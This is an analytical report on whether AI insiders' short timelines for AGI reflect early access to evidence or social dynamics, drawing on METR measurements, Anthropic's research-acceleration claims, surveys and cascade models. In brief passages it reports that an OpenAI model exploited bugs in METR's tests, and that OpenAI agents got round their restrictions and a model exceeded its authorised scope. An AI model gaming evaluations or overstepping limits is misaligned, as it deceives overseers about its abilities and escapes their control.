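# Bubble effects in AI discourse: the expectations of people close to AI labs and the pace of economic change

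## What a bubble in AI discourse is and how one could be recognised

People who build artificial intelligence, invest in it or study its dangers often expect AI to match humans at most cognitive work within a few years, and expect large economic change soon after. So far, adoption, productivity and employment have changed more slowly than many of them predicted. They may be in a bubble, a group whose members hear their own view from one another and mistake the repetition for evidence. This is hard to test, because a group that really had seen the future early would look much the same from outside.

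### The San Francisco consensus

The circle's best-known name comes from Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and has since invested in AI companies and advised governments. He was using the phrase "San Francisco consensus" by April 2025, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). That December, in *The San Francisco Consensus*, an essay for a Stanford collection on the economics of AI, he attributed three premises to most of the people who lead AI development. They trust the "scaling laws", the observed pattern that models improve as developers make them larger. They think superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is two to five years away, and they expect AI to bring humanity unprecedented benefits.

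The short timelines rest largely on an argument about AI research. Schmidt gave the San Francisco version in a March 2026 conference talk, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). In it, a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on a program that does AI research. The program needs only electricity, not housing or pay, so the company runs perhaps a million copies, and progress that was already fast becomes much faster. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. Schmidt said in the same talk that it was not happening yet.

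The dates Schmidt gives vary a little from talk to talk, and so does the event they refer to. In Paris in July 2025, according to Sadki (2025) in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, he said that the people he works with had "all basically convinced themselves" that the entire world would change in two to six years, three on average. In a conversation in Saudi Arabia, which the podcast Moonshots (2025) released that November, he gave three to four years for superintelligence. At Harvard in December he gave four years for AI that learns on its own, and by March 2026 he gave two to three years for superintelligence. All four timelines end in 2028 or 2029, counting from each talk and using the Paris average. Schmidt himself expects slower change than the people he describes. The organisers' summary of the Paris talk, RAISE Summit's *AI and the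 Genesis of a New Epoch*, puts his own figure at about six years, and in Saudi Arabia he said that real superintelligence would probably require another algorithmic breakthrough.

He explains the name with a joke. The believers all live in San Francisco, he said in Saudi Arabia, so "maybe it's the weather or the drugs". In March he claimed that everyone in the city believes it, then corrected this to "everyone I know, anyway". The correction matters more than the joke because it limits the claim to his acquaintances. The joke still has a point, since a belief about technology should not depend on where the believer lives. But several leading laboratories have offices in San Francisco, so people who live there are more likely both to see new models early and to dine with people who agree with them. Their location alone doesn't show which of these influenced their beliefs.

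Schmidt does not claim that the consensus is right. He likens it to the Keynesian consensus after the Second World War and the free-market Washington consensus, each part observation and part ideology, and recalls how badly Silicon Valley overrated the social benefits of the internet in the 2000s. He also reports that some prominent thinkers in the Valley doubt that language models can lead to human-level AI at all, that many Europeans are more sceptical about the speed, and that China has concentrated more on practical uses.

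### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who works at a frontier AI laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), or whose work and social life centre on people who do. This includes many investors, founders and safety researchers, as well as Schmidt.

Lab staff, investors and safety researchers see AI from different positions. Lab staff use models before release and see how training runs turn out, and many of them own shares in their companies. Investors see revenue and sales pitches, and they profit when others become optimistic too. American Affairs describes a small number of investors who engage deeply with the technology and many more who have been slow to grasp what transformative progress would mean. Safety researchers may have entered the field because they already expected powerful AI soon, in which case their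 agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it looks. They can also accept the consensus on when powerful AI will arrive but reject its promise of benefits. Schmidt's essay opens with the quarrel between "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who want it sooner. The labs also differ sharply from one another in culture and intellectual outlook, according to American Affairs.

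The conversation in Saudi Arabia is a small example of the disagreement among insiders that would be lost in an average. Peter Diamandis, the host, suggested that within five years AI could put people in a position to "solve everything", from mathematics to new materials. Schmidt thought this likely. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who runs World Labs, an AI start-up in which Schmidt is an investor, disagreed on stage and accepted a bet against it. All three are insiders by the definition above. Li's caution may come from her work, just as an optimist's confidence may come from theirs. Her company builds models of the physical world, where Schmidt also expects progress to take longer than in mathematics or software.

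### What a timeline puts a date on

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as 10 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2031 and 80 per cent by 2045. Schmidt's "two to six years, three on average" instead describes the spread of best guesses across people. Ten colleagues could all name three years while each gave barely even odds of reaching the milestone by then. Agreement within a group is therefore not the same as confidence, and a critic cannot show that the group is overconfident just by pointing out that its members agree.

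Comparing forecasts requires as much attention to the milestone as to the date. In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but speakers use their own definitions. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) collects three statements that lab leaders made in 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put a system with all human cognitive capabilities three to five years off. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put "powerful AI" two to three years off. Sam Altman said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but gave no date. Definitions of superintelligence vary too. Fortune (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and Schmidt, who sets the much higher bar of exceeding the sum of all humans.

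A worse confusion comes from treating claims about capability, adoption and economic change as the same claim. *Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Adoption* is the use of AI by people and firms, from a first trial to reorganised work. *Economic change* is the resulting change in output, productivity, prices or jobs.

Building a user interface illustrates the difference between capability, adoption and economic change. In his March talk, Schmidt described a programmer at a start-up who writes a specification and a test of whether the result is good, then leaves the AI system to work overnight, from seven in the evening until four in the morning. Schmidt estimated that the same work would once have taken ten programmers at Google six months. If the story is accurate, the capability exists, at least for interfaces of that kind,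 and adoption has begun at one firm. Adoption would be well advanced if, for example, large banks had settled who reviews the code, who is responsible for security flaws and how many designers a team still needs, and were building their customers' screens this way. The economy would have changed once software became so much cheaper or more plentiful, or software firms produced so much more per hour worked, that the change appeared in national statistics. Schmidt himself kept these apart, saying that AI was affecting jobs in software and in some customer service, but "not across the board".

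Some terms make it difficult to separate forecasts of capability, adoption and economic change. The Stanford collection defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings an economic transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution, on a much shorter timescale. A predicted date for transformative AI in that sense combines all three forecasts, so if the date turns out wrong, it is hard to tell which forecast failed. Schmidt's statement in Paris that the entire world will change has the same problem.

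### Epistemic bubbles, echo chambers and overpriced markets

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018; printed in *Episteme* in 2020), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, distinguishes two ways a group can close itself off. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would know everything about new opera but might miss his own country's slide into fascism, because his sources cover too little. An AI engineer whose friends all train models could be in the same position. She would hear about a new test result within the hour but might never hear how long a hospital takes to approve a software purchase.

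Members of an echo chamber hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. To belong, they must accept certain core beliefs, including reasons why non-members are not credible. In the strongest echo chambers, members learn in advance which objections to expect, so each objection seems to confirm the group's story. An AI example might be the belief that anyone who doubts short timelines has not used the latest models, if members assumed this without checking. Schmidt came close to this kind of dismissal in March, when he attributed talk of an imminent crash to the trouble humans have with exponentials. But he also gave a reason that outsiders can dispute on its merits, which was that he and a team had been studying the question for years and had not yet seen the scaling curve slow down.

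Nguyen stresses that everyone has to trust some experts and discount others. Distrust becomes a fault when people discount someone for being an outsider, regardless of that person's record.

Exposure to the missing voices can burst an epistemic bubble, but in an echo chamber it does nothing or strengthens the belief. Evidence of contact with outsiders therefore counts against an epistemic bubble but not against an echo chamber. Insiders do have some contact with outsiders, since the economists Joseph Stiglitz and David Autor contributed to the same collection as Schmidt (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). Yet the collection's editors, whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes, complained that debates about AI's economic future tend to take place among like-minded people, divided by organisation and discipline, and their complaint covers economists as well as engineers.

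"Bubble" also has a separate financial meaning: asset prices higher than future earnings can justify. Schmidt said in Paris that most executives admit the industry is overbuilding and expect their rivals to lose the money. He called this "a classic bubble", though he himself expected software to use up the capacity. A financial bubble can form around a true belief, as when railway and internet investors lost fortunes on technologies that did change the economy. So neither a crash nor a boom in AI shares would show whether insiders owed their timelines to their social circle.

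### When a belief counts as a bubble effect

A bubble effect occurs when the way a group formed, or the way its members talk to each other, leads them to hold a belief more strongly than their evidence warrants. A forecaster who overrates a trend because of bad arithmetic is not an example, since the error has no social cause.

Nguyen calls one source of excess confidence "bootstrapped corroboration". He borrows Wittgenstein's image of a reader who grows surer of a headline with each copy of the same newspaper he reads. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20 per cent chance, or odds of one to four, and doubles those odds for each colleague who expects it. Three colleagues who had weighed separate evidence would take her to eight to four, or 67 per cent. If two of them merely repeat the third, she should double the odds only once, to two to four, or 33 per cent. If she counts all three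 anyway, the difference between 33 and 67 per cent is the bubble effect, and her extra confidence would be unjustified even if AGI arrived in 2029.

A bubble can form without copying. In Nguyen's other example, a man who believes in the Paleo diet picks his advisers because they believe in it too. Each adviser may have reached the view alone, but the man's way of choosing them guaranteed that they would agree. A laboratory that hired people partly for expecting AGI soon would learn little from polling its staff about when AGI will arrive. Nguyen accepts the point, made by the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, that copied agreement can still carry weight if people had good reasons for choosing whom to follow. It is sensible to defer to the colleague who ran the experiment. Deference becomes a problem when others count it as a second experiment, or when it grows into an information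 cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and their own evidence stops reaching the group.

By this test several common charges fall short:

- **Confidence.** Someone who has watched an unreleased model do a job may be very sure that it can, and rightly.
- **Unusual views.** How rare an opinion is outside the group says nothing about the grounds for it inside.
- **Error.** A forecaster who says "70 per cent" ought to be wrong three times in ten.

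Sadki argues that the consensus partly fulfils itself, because its holders direct hundreds of billions of dollars and much of the world's technical talent. A forecast that came true because of this investment could still have been overconfident when they made it, unless they had taken the investment into account.

A large change in someone's forecast doesn't show whether they are in a bubble. In *We have to control AI before it controls us*, a GZERO Media interview about the book he wrote with Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt spoke of near-human AI "within a few decades". He now speaks of years. He may have changed his estimate because of new models or because of the people he now spends time with.

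Better signs of a bubble come from comparing insiders with outsiders and from tracking when beliefs change. If insiders hold stronger beliefs than outsiders who have the same information, something other than that information explains the difference. If newcomers' timelines shorten in the months after they join, before they have seen any results that outsiders have not, conversation within the group is a likelier cause than evidence. If good evidence from outside changes nobody's mind, members may be dismissing it out of distrust. All of these signs are less reliable because labs do not publish everything they know, so an outsider who finds insiders' confidence excessive may simply lack their data.

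Three compatible explanations could account for the gap between what insiders expect and the economic change seen so far. People close to the labs may see the change first, because they use the strongest systems earliest and on the work that suits those systems best. Their shared timelines may also persist partly because of who joins the group, who defers to whom and which doubts people keep to themselves. Finally, slow adoption may limit the pace of economic change however capable the models are, in which case insiders could be right about capability and still be wrong by years about jobs and output.

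## The case that people close to the labs see the change first

The simplest explanation for insiders' short timelines is that their early access gives them better information. If this is right, outsiders should shorten their own timelines once they have the same information.

In November 2026, after an outside evaluator published findings from inside Anthropic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone was surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), he wrote that people with inside information "were already shouting from the rooftops" that this information pointed to short timelines. He also quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued that companies had unreleased models stronger than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration was visible only to someone who counted them.

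Many insiders also use AI daily to write software, the work that it has changed most. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), one employee reports that it had been "~5 months since I last wrote any code myself". Someone in that position can see the change in their own job without waiting for national statistics.

### How METR measures the trend

The public evidence that insiders cite most is a chart by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. The chart uses a measure called the 50 per cent time horizon, which METR's researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

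METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times, relying on expert estimates for some of the others. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t. One way to write such a curve is

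p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, by a factor of 4^(1/k).

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long a person would need, not how long a model can work alone. It also doesn't cover every kind of two-hour task, because METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones that a computer can score. The human times are for a capable newcomer to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

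The figures below through Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last figure comes from METR's later test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
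| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The doubling time for this series depends on the starting date. METR's original paper gave about seven months for the period since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got 89 days for the period since 2024, though a correction in March lowered some recent values. Anthropic uses four months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of about ten if it doubles every three and a half months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the slower rate gives 40 hours a year later and the faster one gives 120 hours, or three working weeks.

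The recent measurements are also very noisy. According to Lee, METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. From o1 to that model, the doubling time is 3.4 months on the central estimate, 4.8 if the true horizon was 5 hours and 2.1 if it was 66. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the model's limit, and it has too few hard ones. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment. Its horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR trusted neither figure.

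In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but if they are right, the trend that insiders were extrapolating in the spring still held in the autumn. *METR Time Horizons* had also described a scenario in which growth slowed to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, and the November figures show no sign of that.

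A second measure gives a similar pace. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, and in September 2026 Epoch put the recent rate at 14 points a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This is weak corroboration, because forecasters derived the rule from models that METR had already tested.

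### From the trend to AI that builds AI

In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the METR trend as one premise in a longer argument. Their next premise is that AI can already carry out well-specified research. At each model release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

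Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, so AI could greatly speed up research without ever learning to choose good problems. If the trend in task length holds, models will manage tasks that take several days in 2026 and weeks in 2027. Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does much of the development while people set its direction, but it also considers full recursive self-improvement plausible. It concludes that the world should have the option of slowing down, and says it would expect to slow down itself if its rivals did too and everyone could verify it.

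The evidence for this case is weakest on judgement. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. METR also found weak judgement in its November tests. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

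Weak judgement would limit the acceleration but not prevent it. Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that haven't been sped up. If AI made half of a lab's work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the lab would move only 1.85 times as fast.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started from a similar premise in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He therefore called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions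 move far more slowly. The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier* do not depend on a 2027 date, and a reader who gave fast self-improvement a 15 per cent chance in the next few years could still accept them.

### What visitors found inside

If insiders know more, people who gain access to their data should move towards their view. Something close to a test of this took place between August and October 2026, when four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this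 share was uncertain.

Mowshowitz reports that the visitors from METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Others changed their minds after reading the report. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized" and shortened his timelines. He updated less towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over AI research, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

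This is the best evidence that insiders saw something first, but it has two weaknesses. First, the people who changed their views were already connected. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the community is small and close-knit, and METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. Second, readers could not check most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers. Anyone who changed their view after reading the published version was relying partly on METR's word.

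The unreleased models changed the estimate less than the talk of secret information suggests. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 times with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure on the same kind of index, which included newer unreleased models, was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models mattered more for the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

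The cause of the acceleration is still in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle this while the relevant data stay private.

Not all the data from inside the labs support short timelines. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four to eight hours. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that projections from test scores overstate these lengths by factors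 of 33 and 41.

The same numbers can support both readings. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two task lengths puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. In the same fit, the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. With two points for each month, the fit is crude, especially at 80 per cent, but it suggests why a researcher who can discard failed attempts might see rapid progress while a manager who needs dependable work sees little.

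Insiders' impressions of their own speed deserve less weight than such measurements. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR called this very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers and partly because a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

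### Hype and costly acts

People often reply that labs exaggerate AI's power because exaggeration sells. The timing of Anthropic's June warning invites suspicion. As Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, the company published it while preparing to go public, when it was valued at almost a trillion dollars. Also, a company that offers to pause if its rivals do gives up nothing until they agree.

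Some insiders' actions are harder to explain as salesmanship. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing a letter takes little effort, but many signatories would probably lose money if the industry slowed down.

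Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. His resignation is evidence that he believed his warning, because someone who thought the danger was invented would have had good reason to stay and collect the shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

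Companies have also given up revenue. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, and Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got round their restrictions, and the shelved model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Both decisions are weak evidence that OpenAI expects AGI soon, because a company that expected it in 2045 might have done the same.

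People who accept such losses are probably not hyping AI deliberately, but they are no less likely to be honestly mistaken. Coxon could be sincere and still have the date wrong by twenty years, though his warning about danger does not depend on a particular date. Resignations also give a lopsided sample of opinion, because employees who think the risk is slight rarely announce that they are staying. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, but Lichtenberg warns that this reach does not make the claim more credible.

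### Where inside access stops helping

Someone who has seen an unreleased model knows part of what customers will be able to buy in a few months. This helps them forecast the next release and, if the trend holds, perhaps the one after it. It is little help in forecasting whether a hospital will buy the product, reorganise its wards around it or change how many people it employs, because the hospital's managers have the inside information on those questions.

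Anthropic accepts much of this. *When AI builds itself* concedes that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how industry produces goods or how societies organise themselves. Even with more intelligence, finding out what a drug does over decades of use would take decades. METR likewise warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so AI's lead in software does not establish when it will be able to do other work.

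A forecaster can estimate separately when AI capabilities will arrive and whether rapid economic growth will follow. In an Epoch podcast from about 2025, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the group, compared timelines with his colleague Erdil. Barnett's median for the capabilities that could support economic growth of 30 per cent a year was 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less. But he was only 70 to 80 per cent sure that such growth would follow even if AI were as good as humans at everything, so his median for the growth itself was about 20 years or slightly more. If we take 75 per cent as the middle of his range, he must be two-thirds sure that the capability has arrived before he can be half sure of the growth. Inside knowledge of the next model could greatly change the probability he gives to the capability while barely changing the 75 per cent.

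## The case that social dynamics help sustain short timelines

Early access to models cannot be the only reason that insiders agree. Investors and outside safety researchers usually see new models when the public does, yet many share the labs' timelines. Insiders also tend to agree about what will happen to jobs, though training models gives them no special data on that. So part of the agreement may come from who joins the group, whom its members trust and what they gain by holding its views. This could happen even if every member were honest and intelligent.

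### Who joins and who speaks up

AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies AI forecasts, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that AGI researchers will tend to give shorter timelines than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic are more likely to specialise in AGI.

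Suppose that equally well-informed people make best guesses spread evenly between 2030 and 2070, with a median of 2050. If everyone who guesses a date before 2040 joins the field and nobody else does, the median is 2035 inside the field and 2055 outside it. This gap arises without anyone reasoning badly or changing their mind. The insiders' median is 15 years earlier than the whole population's, while the outsiders' is only five years later, because there are more outsiders. AI Impacts likewise expects most of the bias to be in the smaller, selected group.

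The best-known data are old and sparse. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, sorts public predictions by who made them and estimates the year by which each person thought human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. That is the order one would expect from selection. But there were only 41 statements in all, including six from futurists and six from "everyone else", made over at least 12 years.

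AI Impacts concedes that AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more, so it treats the gap of about two decades between them and other AI researchers as an upper limit on the bias. The futurists gave dates as early as the AGI researchers' without doing the same technical work. This is evidence against the expertise explanation, but it is very weak because it rests on only six statements.

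Philosophy of religion is a clearer example of the same problem. According to *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, 70 per cent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16 per cent of all respondents to a large survey of philosophers. The specialists may have better arguments, or people who already believed in God may have been keener to specialise, and the percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

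Early predictions are also more likely to be published than late ones. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others have no reason to. Someone who collected predictions from the books would find only the early ones.

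Evidence that doubters leave is harder to find. The best-known departures, like the resignations described above, are by people who think the danger is greater than their employers admit. Engineers who leave because they have come to find AGI implausible probably don't write publicly about it.

The wider field is less united than the circle around the labs. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers, more than three-quarters of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Only 51 per cent agreed that AGI was inevitable, which is a much weaker claim than that it will arrive within three years. Another 24 per cent disagreed, and the rest did neither. Selection into the labs would produce this contrast between the labs and the wider field, but so would inside information.

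Selection is much worse at explaining why timelines change. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from the previous year's survey. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, so an influx of enthusiasts is unlikely to have caused the shift. Researchers had probably changed their minds, and the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is an obvious reason.

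### Deference and double counting

Most people who state a timeline have not worked it out themselves. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating one another's views as independent when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He expected this to make them overconfident, because they would think they had more evidence than they did. He also worried that the people who talked to each other most would converge on similar dates for no good reason.

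A commenter on Clarke's post described a case from 2018, when more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a particular threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those smart people, who cited other smart people and, in the end, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The dozen opinions had all come from one person. The commenter adds that Hassabis was right, and that AI reached the threshold about a year later. The people who repeated his view did well to believe it, but anyone who counted their opinions as independent evidence would still have been too confident.

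Clarke's post also advertised a survey, which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered in October 2022. Much of the public discussion of AI safety takes place on these two forums. The survey asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety work. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed. The organisers then grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Agreement among these three would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among people who had formed their views independently.

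The survey's respondents were self-selected, and they may have exaggerated their independence, since having one's own view carries prestige on these forums. Some of the people named less often may themselves have deferred to Cotra or Kokotajlo, which would make the circle of sources even smaller. The respondents were also forum users in 2022, who may differ a good deal from lab employees in 2026.

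It also isn't clear that deference makes timelines short. At the time, people associated Cotra with the dates 2040 and 2050, much later than today's San Francisco consensus. Deference moves a group's dates towards those of the people it trusts, whether those dates are early or late. This can explain why insiders' dates are close together, but explaining why they are early requires something more, such as a habit of trusting people who were selected for optimism.

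Two other comments under Clarke's post describe subtler versions of the problem. One reader pointed out that people often defer without noticing. Someone who hears a timeline and the technical reasons for it may think the reasons persuaded them, when they are mostly trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the best counterarguments. Another reader described "anti-deference", in which people become surer that AGI is near after hearing a critic such as Gary Marcus doubt deep learning. If this happens often, the group has some features of an echo chamber as well as an epistemic bubble.

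Clarke asked people to name the person they were deferring to. He did not ask them to stop deferring, since few of them have time to study the question.

### How a cascade settles on the wrong answer

Deference can mislead a group even when every member reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) proved this with a simple model in which people choose in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has private evidence and sees the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them.

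To apply the model to timelines, suppose that people announce in turn whether they expect AGI by 2030. Yes and no start out equally likely, and each person's private evidence points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

The first person follows her own evidence. The second can work out what her evidence was, so he agrees with her if his own points the same way and tosses a coin if it doesn't. The chance that both announce the right answer is

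0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

and the chance that both announce the wrong one is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195.

In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they disagree, so their announcements cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

If the first two people agree, the third should join them even if her own evidence points the other way, because the chance that they are right is still 57 per cent. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her announcement, so he faces the same choice and also joins them. From then on everyone copies, and no new evidence reaches the group. The chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent. In more than 99 per cent of cases, a cascade has begun by the time six people have spoken.

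A majority vote on the same private evidence would do far better, if people voted before hearing one another:

| Method | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% |
| Cascade, however many people join | 25% |
| Majority of 3 | 22% |
| Majority of 11 | 8% |
| Majority of 21 | 3% |

A cascade of a thousand people is thus barely more reliable than one person. The people in it need not be overconfident, though. If they understand how the cascade formed, they will correctly give the popular answer odds of about three to one before considering their own evidence. The bubble effect appears when somebody treats each person's agreement as separate evidence. Ten people who agreed on the basis of separate evidence would justify odds of nearly 5,000 to one.

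Leaders make this problem worse. If the first speaker is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second person copies her and so does everyone else. With a leader who is right 75 per cent of the time, the whole group is wrong 25 per cent of the time, whatever the others know. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the leader were slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second person would then use his own evidence. Heads of labs are natural leaders in this sense because others reasonably assume they know more.

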